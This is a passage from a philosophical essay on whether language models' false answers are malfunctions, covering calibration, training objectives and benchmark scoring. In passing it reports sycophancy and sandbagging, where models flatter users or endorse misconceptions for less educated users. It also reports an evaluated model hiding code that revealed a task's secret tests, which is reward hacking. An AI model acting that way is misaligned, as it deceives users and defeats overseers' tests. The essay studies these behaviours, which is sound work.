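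Rounding is a better example for de Haas and Houkes, because it involves no bug. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two chips that both work correctly may add a model's numbers in different orders. If the model gives two dates almost the same probability, the rounding difference can change which date it outputs, even if it always picks the most probable token.

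The designers could have fixed the order of addition, which would have made the results repeatable but would not have made either date correct. The example shows that a model's output can vary without a design error or a hardware failure, so the software alone does not determine the output. It does not show that the model has malfunctioned, since rounding is a normal part of computer arithmetic.

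### Weights that nobody wrote

In the addition program, someone can point to the plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign, but DeepSeek-V3 has no line of code in which a programmer mistyped a birthday. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) describes the cause of a network's wrong behavior as spread across its structure, where ordinary debugging tools cannot reach it. Engineers write the software that trains and runs the model, and that software can have ordinary bugs, but the training process sets the weights. Turing similarly expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

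A language model's weights may not have a design they could depart from. Suppose a company runs its own copy of a chatbot and gets a wrong date from it. The cause might be a faulty chip, a corrupted weight file or bad training.

If a faulty chip makes a model output the wrong date, the weights are still intact, and the same file will give the right date on another computer. This is a hardware malfunction, and everyone in the debate can accept that.

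If the file is corrupted, moving it to another computer won't help, but replacing it with a fresh copy from the developer will. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one of a program's instructions. They say it is debatable whether the software has malfunctioned, and suggest that the fault may always lie with the hardware. But if someone copied the corrupted file to a perfect disk and ran it on a perfect computer, the date would still be wrong. The damaged disk caused the defect, but the defect is now in the file. By Floridi and colleagues' own definition, this copy dysfunctions, because it performs worse than people can justifiably expect of copies of that model.

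They could answer that a file with altered weights is a different model that is working perfectly. Jespersen and Carrara (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction*, distinguish a reading of "a malfunctioning F" on which it is still an F from one on which it isn't. Calling the altered file a different model requires the second reading, as did Davies's argument about diseased hearts, and the same reply works here. The file was copied from the developer's file and shares nearly all its structure, so it is much more natural to call it a damaged copy than a new model that nobody released.

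If the training was bad, a fresh copy gives the same wrong date, so comparing copies will not reveal the problem. But the training may still have departed from its plan. For instance, a bug might have made the training software skip half the documents that the developers meant to use. The weights would then differ from those the planned training would have produced. Nobody could say exactly what the right weights were, though, because training usually starts from random numbers, and two faultless runs would end with different weights.

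The training may also have gone exactly to plan, using documents that never mentioned the birthday. In that case the model has not departed from any plan or master copy. It has failed only if something else gave it the function of answering correctly, such as its developers' intentions, its users' purposes or the effects that training selected for.

A faulty chip and a corrupted file therefore differ mainly in where the damage is, and each can be compared with a sound one. A badly trained model differs from both in a more important way, because no copy of it does better. Floridi and colleagues allow that if no camera of a particular model could take pictures, one might call that camera model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. People could likewise compare a chatbot with other chatbots, but a poor record on facts would count as dysfunction only if chatbots are supposed to get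 facts right.

### Side effects and "issues"

Even if a language model's only function is to produce plausible text, its falsehoods might still be misfunctions, meaning harmful side effects of a model that does its job. The first premise of the argument that nothing has malfunctioned is that a thing malfunctions only if it fails at its function. That premise is false in Floridi and colleagues' wider sense of "malfunction", which includes misfunctions.

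Their test is whether the side effect is avoidable. Petrol cars pollute, but they do not misfunction as long as no comparable car could avoid polluting. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor does misfunction, because other ovens don't. Many chatbot falsehoods also seem avoidable, since gpt-5-thinking-mini produced far fewer than o4-mini on SimpleQA. But a side effect such as a camera's heat is separate from the pictures the camera takes, and when a model gives a false date, the date is what the user asked for. It seems more natural to ask whether the model was supposed to give a true date than to call the false one a side effect.

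Pantsar and Fabry suggest the milder word "issues" for a chatbot's factual mistakes. They use "bug" for cases where software does not run as its programmers intended, and "issue" for any problem in developing or using it. In their view, factual mistakes are usually unrelated to hardware defects or bugs, including bugs during training. More likely, the training did not pick up the patterns needed for accurate answers. They also think calling such mistakes errors is misleading. Developers use vast amounts of data and have limited resources for fine-tuning, so some mistakes seem inevitable, and the system is designed to work only most of the time.

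Whether this rules out bugs depends on what it means for software to run as its programmers intended. If it means only that the computer carries out the code correctly, the birthday replies probably involved no bug. If it also covers results, and the programmers intended accurate answers, every factual mistake is a bug. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison uses "bug" in this broader sense for "sycophancy", in which a model flatters a user's stated beliefs, and "sandbagging", in which a model is more likely to endorse common misconceptions if the user seems less educated. Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain sandbagging, since the same model is more likely to get the facts right for users who seem more educated.

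A mistake can be a malfunction even if some mistakes are inevitable. A kettle factory may expect one kettle in a thousand to be faulty, but that kettle is still faulty. A chatbot that lacks a fact can also avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer, an option the birthday prompt gave DeepSeek-V3.

"Issue" is broad enough that people can accept the term whether or not they think the model malfunctioned. But Pantsar and Fabry also say that developers fine-tune a chatbot to write coherently, get facts right and avoid harmful content, and that the chatbot is supposed to be accurate. If so, producing plausible text is not its only function, and a false answer is a functional failure even when it is not a bug.

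## Whether training to predict text gives a model any function concerned with truth

Pantsar and Fabry attribute the aim of getting facts right to fine-tuning. A base model has had no fine-tuning, so if it has a function concerned with truth, that function must come from training to predict text.

### What lowers the loss

The training objective in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

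*L*(*p̂*) = E[−log *p̂*(*x*)]

Here *x* is a piece of text drawn from *p*, the distribution behind the training text; *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *x*; and E is the average over all such pieces. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.91.

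The training loss falls when the model gives more probability to what people wrote. If people have continued the same words in several ways, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of those continuations. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that many other loss functions would not push a model toward those frequencies. Truth affects the loss only through its effect on what people write.

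Pretraining also never scores text that the model has produced. It compares the model's probabilities with existing text, and people use those probabilities to generate new text later. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that prediction and generation call for different things. A phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program uses the same probabilities to write sentences about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why, nearly all of them will be false. The second premise of the argument that nothing has malfunctioned is that a language model's function is to produce plausible text. This is slightly inaccurate for a base model, because pretraining adjusts the model to predict text, not to produce it.

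### Whether gradient descent is selection

On an etiological theory, a base model has the function of predicting text only if its training was a kind of selection, or close enough to one. Base models are trained by gradient descent. For each weight, the software calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the loss on the current text, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce it.

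Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to give a model functions. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. They concede that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they think this makes no difference because both processes have a clear goal and let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of it.

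Randomness may not matter to whether training gives a model a function, but the lack of competing variants might. The dark moths of Manchester competed with pale moths, which birds ate, but gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of weights, with no second set to eliminate.

Garson (2016) gives a wider account of function that may help here. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer to reproduce more than other members of a population or to outlast them (differential retention). Connections in the brain are an example. If a newborn kitten has one eye covered, connections from the open eye take over most of the visual cortex, and those from the covered eye withdraw. Kittens raised in complete darkness keep roughly normal connections from both eyes, so disuse alone doesn't explain the withdrawal, and the connections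 seem to compete.

However, this account does not straightforwardly cover gradient descent. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, contrasts neural selection with neural construction, in which activity strengthens a connection or grows a new one without displacing any other. Construction is "directed", which reduces the need for later elimination, and Garson does not treat it as a source of functions by itself. A step of gradient descent looks more like construction, because it strengthens whatever would have improved the prediction.

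Some parts of a network do seem to displace others. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used on clock faces. It first memorized the answers to its training examples, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. If the general method made the memorized answers unnecessary, one part outlasted another because of what it did, which is much closer to what Garson requires.

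Garson's account has its own problem, because it seems to give functions to things that have none. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then described rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Garson has since accepted that the theory needs a substantive revision.

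Prediction also counts as a function of the model on other grounds, which don't depend on whether gradient descent resembles the evolution of moths. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback can settle what counts as success for a system, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this idea to language models. On Millikan's account of derived functions, if the training software has the function of producing weights that predict text well, the weights inherit the function of predicting it, as a chameleon's new shade inherits the function of hiding the animal. Developers also compare training runs and keep the ones that do best, which is selection in the ordinary sense.

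### A birthday, a myth and Einstein

Suppose a base model's only function is to predict text as well as possible. This is the narrowest account of its function and the one most favorable to the view that falsehoods are normal operation. Even on this account, some false outputs are malfunctions and others are not.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best prediction a model can make without more information gives each date a probability of 1/365 (ignoring 29 February), for an expected loss of 5.90. A model that gave half its probability to one date and spread the rest evenly would have a higher expected loss, 6.57. Yet a date sampled from the best prediction is wrong 364 times in 365. A base model is also unlikely to decline to answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala) observes that text rarely breaks off with a remark like "actually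 never mind, I have no idea", so a good predictor gives such remarks little probability.

Whether the wrong date is a failure depends on the standard of comparison. Kalai and colleagues note that a model whose probabilities exactly matched *p* would make no errors if the text contained none, but that it would need a prohibitively large amount of training data. Compared with that ideal model, the model that gives the wrong date has failed to predict correctly because it lacked information. It has not malfunctioned, just as a kettle that stays cold in a power cut has not malfunctioned. If the standard is instead what any model could do with the same training text, the model has not failed at all, so it has not malfunctioned either.

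Suppose that 70 percent of the passages about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon state that it is, and the rest correctly state that it isn't. If nothing earlier in a passage indicates which answer follows, the best predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 3.23. The best predictor repeats the myth 70 percent of the time if the software samples its answers, and every time if the software always picks the most probable one.

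In this case the false output fulfills the model's function, and a model that stuck to the truth would fail at it. Predicting text is therefore not a truth-directed function. Real passages usually contain clues about what comes next, and a good predictor would give the myth less probability in an astronomy textbook than in a collection of amazing facts. But it would do so because the two kinds of book tend to say different things, regardless of which is right.

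The training text states Einstein's birthday, 14 March, many times and almost always correctly. Suppose a model gives that date a probability of only 0.001. Its loss is 6.91 whenever a passage states the date, whereas a model that gave it 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01. Answers sampled from the first model will be wrong 999 times in 1,000 because it predicts text badly. These false answers result from a functional failure even if the model's only function is to predict text. So someone who thinks language models are mere text predictors cannot conclude that every falsehood comes from a model working as it should.

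A false output is not enough to show that a model has malfunctioned, because a malfunction requires a defect. Comparing the model with similar ones can provide evidence of a defect. Kalai and colleagues report that large models rarely get frequently mentioned facts such as Einstein's birthday wrong, so a large model that does is performing worse than others of its kind.

Other bad predictions come from a limitation shared by a whole type of model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how one would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each, although "her mind" should follow in one and "his mind" in the other. If both sentences are equally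 common, it is wrong at least half the time. No trigram model could do better, so whether this failure to predict is a malfunction depends again on whether a poor design counts as a defect.

Even a model that gives 14 March a probability of 0.99 will produce some other answer about once in 100 samples, because of chance in sampling rather than a bad prediction.

### How much error good prediction requires

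Kalai and Vempala prove that a language model that predicts well, in the sense of being *calibrated*, must state falsehoods at a certain rate. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if statements it generates with a given probability appear with that probability in natural text.

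Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. It uses a result from Alan Turing about how often new things turn up. If 20 percent of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about 20 percent of the facts in further text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements outside its training text. Nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training text provides no basis for separating them.

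The theorem states that, with at least 99 percent probability over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

*M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once among the *n* training documents, and "miscalibration" measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The third term is tiny when possible false statements far outnumber true ones. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The proof assumes that every training document is accurate and contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that the statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse because real training text contains errors.

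The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, or about facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references have some other cause, possibly a model's limited capacity to store titles. An invented reference would then resemble the Einstein case more than the unrecorded birthday case.

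Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general bound by comparing generating text with an apparently easier task, which is to judge whether a given piece of text is valid or an error. Half the test items are valid and half are random errors. They turn the language model into a judge by treating a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

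error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid texts and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration.

The unrecorded birthday is a good check on the bound. It has one valid date and 364 errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the judge rejects them all. This is correct for the errors but wrong for the valid date, which makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is one half. Since *δ* is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is very slightly higher.

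The more general bound also covers models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It links errors to the loss through *δ*. If *δ* is not zero, multiplying the probabilities above the cutoff by some factor, then rescaling the total to 1, would reduce the loss. Training that has reached a minimum should therefore leave *δ* small, and a model with a small *δ* can do little to avoid errors about facts it could not learn. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly. A model that predicts text well will therefore produce some false outputs. This supports Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view that nothing has gone wrong, but only for facts that the training text leaves open.

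### Why an inevitable error can still be a malfunction

Some researchers argue that no language model could avoid hallucination. If they are right, it may seem unfair to call any false output a malfunction.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a model as hallucinating if its output differs on at least one input from a "ground truth" function, which assigns a single correct output to every possible string of text. They imagine a numbered list of models, including each model at every stage of its training, and a numbered list of strings. They construct a ground truth that differs from model 0's output on string 0, from model 1's output on string 1, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one string wrong. A similar construction produces a ground truth on which every model gets infinitely many strings wrong.

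The proof is sound, but it constructs the correct answers specifically to disagree with the models. It therefore has little bearing on questions about birthdays, and it does not show that any model must be wrong about Einstein. Under its definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination whenever the ground truth is a different output. Kalai and colleagues, who do not count "I don't know" as an error, describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

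Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of the theorem by Xu and colleagues but show that it is compatible with a very low error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on every prompt longer than a million characters and right on all others. It is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but if only one prompt in a billion is that long, it errs once in a billion uses. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can be made as small as anyone likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method, and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. If a model often hallucinates in practice, they argue, people should attribute this to its data or algorithm, not to a theorem about all possible models.

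Even if some errors are inevitable, they can still be malfunctions, just as a kettle can be faulty even though the factory expects to make some faulty ones. It also doesn't follow that any particular error is inevitable. For example, a model might be bound to get a few obscure facts wrong, such as what someone ate for lunch, without having to be wrong about Einstein.

The inevitability of a false output matters when no sound model in the same position could have avoided that particular output. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to decrypt a well-encrypted message, which no feasible computation could do. A wrong guess is not evidence of a defect, because a model without defects could not have decrypted the message either. But such a model could have declined to guess, so the false output was avoidable even though the failure to decrypt was not.

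### Facts as a means to prediction

On the account so far, truth is relevant to a base model only where it coincides with what people write. The best objection is that a model might predict text *by* keeping track of facts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model that encodes some physics can more easily predict the next word of a physics textbook. Training to predict text would then select for parts that track features of the world. They cite experiments in which a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had internal activity that reflected the state of the board.

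An effect can be a function even when it is a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population of antelopes in which selection favored an altered form of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered form took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture and survived better. Each of these effects helped cause the selection, so an etiological theory seems to count them all as functions of the altered hemoglobin. If tracking facts is a step toward predicting text, it may likewise be the function of some part of a model. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) attributes a view of this kind to several philosophers but doubts that training history is the right source of functions for things that people build and use.

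It is hard to say whether training selected part of a model for tracking facts or for tracking what people write about them. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs, which catch flies by flicking their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. If all such things in a frog's pond are flies, then a mechanism that detects small, dark, moving things also detects flies, and natural selection seems to favor both abilities equally. The distinction still matters, because a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the mechanism is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

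The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two leading answers to the question of what the signal in a frog's brain means when the frog strikes at prey. Millikan argues that it means roughly "frog food", because the presence of food explains why tongue strikes fed frogs in the past. Neander argues that it means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value and so cannot have been selected for detecting it. Other philosophers combine the two answers, or accept that the signal has no single exact meaning.

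Part of a language model might respond to words about Einstein's birth by raising the probability of "14 March". Its function could be to track when Einstein was born, or to track what people write about that date. In the training text the two nearly always match, just as the small dark things in the pond are nearly always flies.

To separate the text from the fact, suppose that Einstein was really born on 15 March and that every record is wrong. The part would reduce the loss exactly as much as before. A frog, by contrast, gets no nourishment from a pellet that looks like a fly. Millikan can therefore choose food over dark specks as what the frog's function concerns, and the same reasoning favors the text over the fact for the model. Neander's theory has a different result for the frog, but if we extend it from the senses to language models, it also seems to favor the text, because the part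 responds to words.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory similarly argues, using a theory of Millikan's type, that word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language software represents words, describe the contexts in which words appear. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues instead that the internal states of text-trained models can be about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems selected for using language adequately.

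Cojocariu's objection is persuasive for isolated facts, which a model can predict by storing what people wrote, but weaker for facts that follow from rules. The sum 48,217 + 36,594 has probably never appeared in the training text, so the model has no stored answer to repeat. A model that reliably gives high probability to "84,811", and does as well on other new sums, must have some way of adding. If training kept the part responsible because it added correctly, then adding correctly is a step in the explanation of its success, like the antelopes' oxygen uptake. The part then has a function concerned with truth, even though the model as a whole was trained only to predict text.

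The function of the part of the model that completes sums remains somewhat indeterminate. One could still describe it as tracking what careful writers put after an equals sign, rather than the correct answer, and no amount of correct arithmetic in the training text would refute that description. But the two descriptions differ only where careful writers get their sums wrong, so for most false sums the choice between them makes no difference.

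The model can also state a falsehood while this part works perfectly. Suppose the text so far is a child's homework, full of sums in which the child forgot to carry the one. A good predictor would give considerable probability to another wrong answer, and it might get that answer by working out the right one and then leaving out the carry.

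## Whether later training gives a model the function of saying what is true

A base model that continues a child's faulty homework with another wrong sum has predicted well. A company that sells a homework helper wants the right sum and uses post-training to get it. Post-training adjusts the same weights to produce different effects. If training for an effect can give a model a function, as some etiological theories allow, an assistant could have functions that its base model lacked.

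Post-training can even make a model worse at what pretraining trained it to do. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. They matched less closely after OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more probable.

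Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that fine-tuning may give a model's outputs descriptive functions, which means roughly that the outputs are supposed to fit the way things are. They argue that the outputs of base models lack these functions, but that those of models fine-tuned for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, agreement with sources) may have them. In their view, a system needs outputs with descriptive functions in order to assert anything. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They conclude that these fine-tuned models still assert nothing, because they cannot be sanctioned.

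A thing can malfunction even if it can't be sanctioned. A thermometer that reads 30°C in a freezer is broken, though nobody can punish it. So a fine-tuned model's false answer could be a malfunction even if the model hasn't asserted anything. Whether it is one would depend on what the model was tuned to do. If a chatbot repeats a mistake from an airline's refund page, its answer is grounded in the source but incorrect, which would be a malfunction only if the chatbot was tuned to be correct and not just grounded.

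### Imitating good answers

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on questions paired with good answers and raises the probability of each token in the answers. It lowers the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on different text, so truth again matters only through its effect on what people wrote.

Imitation can also train a model to give wrong answers. Suppose an example gives the birthday of someone whom the pretraining text never mentions. The model can lower its loss by memorizing that date, but also by becoming more likely to produce a date whenever a question asks for one. This second change will lead to wrong answers about other people whose birthdays it hasn't learned.

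Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found a pattern of this kind. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to imitate correct reference answers to a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets. On average, the model answered 53.1 percent of the questions wrongly and 32.1 percent correctly before this training, and declined the rest. Afterward, it answered 75.2 percent wrongly and 24.8 percent correctly, and declined none. The researchers think that imitating answers it did not know encouraged the model to go beyond its knowledge.

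One remedy is to include "I don't know" among the answers the model learns to imitate. For each training question, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers from the model and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". This method, called R-Tuning, reduced wrong answers to 33.5 percent, but it also reduced correct answers to 19.9 percent.

R-Tuning did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the training. The original model solved 83 percent of them, while the R-Tuned model solved 2.4 percent and declined to answer 91.3 percent. The R-Tuned model had apparently learned to write "I don't know" without learning to detect when that was true. If it could still do the arithmetic after the training, many of those replies were false in their ordinary sense.

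### Ratings from people

Developers also train assistants on human preferences. People compare answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, while limiting how far its behavior changes. A newer method, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable.

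In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can connect a model's internal states to the world. On their view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. They imagine judges who rank answers solely by factual accuracy. Training on these rankings would favor internal states that help the model get facts right, so success in training would depend on the facts as well as on patterns in language.

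A model could have the function of saying what is true and still make mistakes, since an internal state can have the function of tracking birthdays and still get some wrong. But Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim that a model has this function to subjects on which its tuning emphasized accuracy.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since fine-tuning is not what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's states can have meaning whether or not its performance is impressive, as the states of many simple organisms do. The reply seems right, and it applies to functions too. Fitting a thermostat is a small part of building a heater, but without one, no part of the heater has the function of responding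 to the temperature.

They imagine a base model that, by coincidence, finishes pretraining with exactly the same weights as a fully trained assistant. On their account, the base model would lack whatever functions the assistant gained from preference tuning. If both gave the same wrong birthday, the assistant might have failed at a function concerned with truth, while the base model had not. Anyone who thinks the two answers should be judged the same way has a reason to doubt that training history determines whether a false answer is a malfunction.

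A more direct objection is that raters supply opinions, which may be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that the internal states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of model outputs. The paper holds that this does not rule out understanding, because a system can be competent about the world without representing it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly holds that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide training data and ratings, who can easily distort those truths.

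Training on raters' preferences follows what the raters believe, even where they are wrong. Suppose a developer asks raters to prefer the more accurate answer, and most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will prefer answers that repeat this myth, and training will make the myth more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière's imaginary judges avoid this problem only because their rankings are assumed to match the facts.

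A model that learns only from ratings is not penalized for a false answer that the raters approve of. A pupil who learns geography entirely from teachers can still be corrected by experience, since someone who follows a wrong map gets lost even if every teacher approved of it. Without this difference, the argument might seem to prove too much, because the pupil also learns from other people but has beliefs about rivers, not teachers. Grindrod makes a similar point about causal connections. A model's contact with the world passes through other people's language, but so does much of our own contact with the things we talk about.

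Still, the facts can help explain the ratings. If raters look up each answer in a reliable encyclopedia, they approve of the true ones because they are true. Being true then regularly helps an answer win approval, much as taking up more oxygen helped the antelopes with altered hemoglobin survive. A part of the model that training strengthened because it got such answers right could have the function of getting them right. If raters cannot check an answer, they may judge it by its fluency or by how well it fits their opinions, and the case for a function of saying what is true is much weaker.

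Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that such training may have limited reach. Their version of preference training reduced Llama's wrong answers on CRAG, the set they used for training, from 44.5 to 35.3 percent. Wrong answers became more common on the other three sets, rising from 49.2 to 60.8 percent on Natural Questions. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents with each question, the same method reduced wrong answers on all four sets, though only slightly on one. These figures come from one small model, but they fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to the subjects that the tuning covered.

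### Answers that a program can check

Some rewards do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If a developer rewards a model only when the checker accepts its proof, an invalid proof gets no reward, even if it would have convinced many mathematicians.

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. Nobody refuted it until 1966, when L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found that

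27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A language model could be trained on text that ends in 1960 and then rewarded by a program that checks arithmetic. The program would reward a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture even if everyone who wrote the training text had believed the conjecture. The reward would then favor a truth that contradicts human belief, so the claim that fine-tuning directs a model toward human beliefs does not hold for this kind of training.

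People write the checker, choose the axioms and translate the theorem into formal language. If someone mistranslates the theorem, the model can earn the reward by proving the wrong statement. But if the checker is sound, that statement will still follow from the axioms, so there is a strong case that a model trained in this way has a truth-directed function, at least for its formal proofs.

Other automatic checks are looser. If a program checks only the final number in a mathematics problem, a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out will earn the full reward. Training will then make the false steps more probable along with the correct result. Tests of computer code usually try only some of the possible inputs, so incorrect code can pass them.

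Models sometimes exploit such gaps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. Training on a test like that rewards any submission that passes, whether or not its code is correct.

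If a model gained the function of saying what is true from training on checked proofs, that function would not automatically extend to its statements about people's birthdays. Human fingers evolved their present form long before keyboards existed, so typing is not their biological function, even though we type with them. Likewise, the same weights produce both the proofs and the statements about birthdays, but if the reward depended only on proofs, getting birthdays right does not help explain why training favored those weights.

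Proving theorems would not supply the missing dates either, though it might help with facts that a model can work out. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reliably counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word one letter at a time. But a model cannot work out a birthday that it has never seen and has no way to look up.

A habit of checking one's work or admitting ignorance might carry over to new subjects more easily than knowledge does. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions with a reward that penalized wrong answers, then gave it the GSM8K mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3 to 12.7 percent, and the share of problems it declined rose from 0.7 to 2.7 percent. This is modest evidence that the habit can carry over from facts to mathematics. Training on proofs could also spread the opposite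 habit, because if a failed proof is penalized no more than giving up, the model should always attempt one.

### How a scoring rule can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at an unknown birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

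The rule also discourages answers that are true but vague. Adam Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, but a test that requires an exact date gives the answer "sometime in the autumn" the same score as the false answer "3 July".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. In several of the tests, another language model grades the answers and may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Companies need not use the rules of these public tests in training, but a company that keeps whichever version of its model scores best on them is still selecting for a tendency to guess.

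Their alternative is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so it should decline. At 95 percent, it can expect 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. A random guess at a birthday would cost almost 9 points on average. Some examinations for people have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

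Suppose a developer has trained a model under the rule with no penalty for wrong answers, and the model guesses a birthday wrongly. Under this rule, a model earns a point only for the right answer, however plausible a wrong one may be. If the rule gave the model a function, that function was to answer correctly as often as possible, so the wrong date is a functional failure.

The false guess is probably not a malfunction, however. A sound model trained under the same rule would also have guessed, and without relevant information it would nearly always have been wrong. Similarly, many healthy sperm cells never reach an egg. The argument that nothing has malfunctioned therefore reaches the right conclusion about this model, but it rests on the false premise that the model's only function is to produce plausible text.

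If the developer used the penalty of 9 points, however, a sound model would decline to give a birthday it had no information about. If the trained model guesses anyway under conditions like those of its training, it does worse than a sound model would, which is evidence of a defect. A wrong answer that had a 95 percent chance of being right would still be bad luck. So two models could give the same wrong date in reply to the same question, and only one of them might have malfunctioned.

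### Experiments that reward "I don't know"

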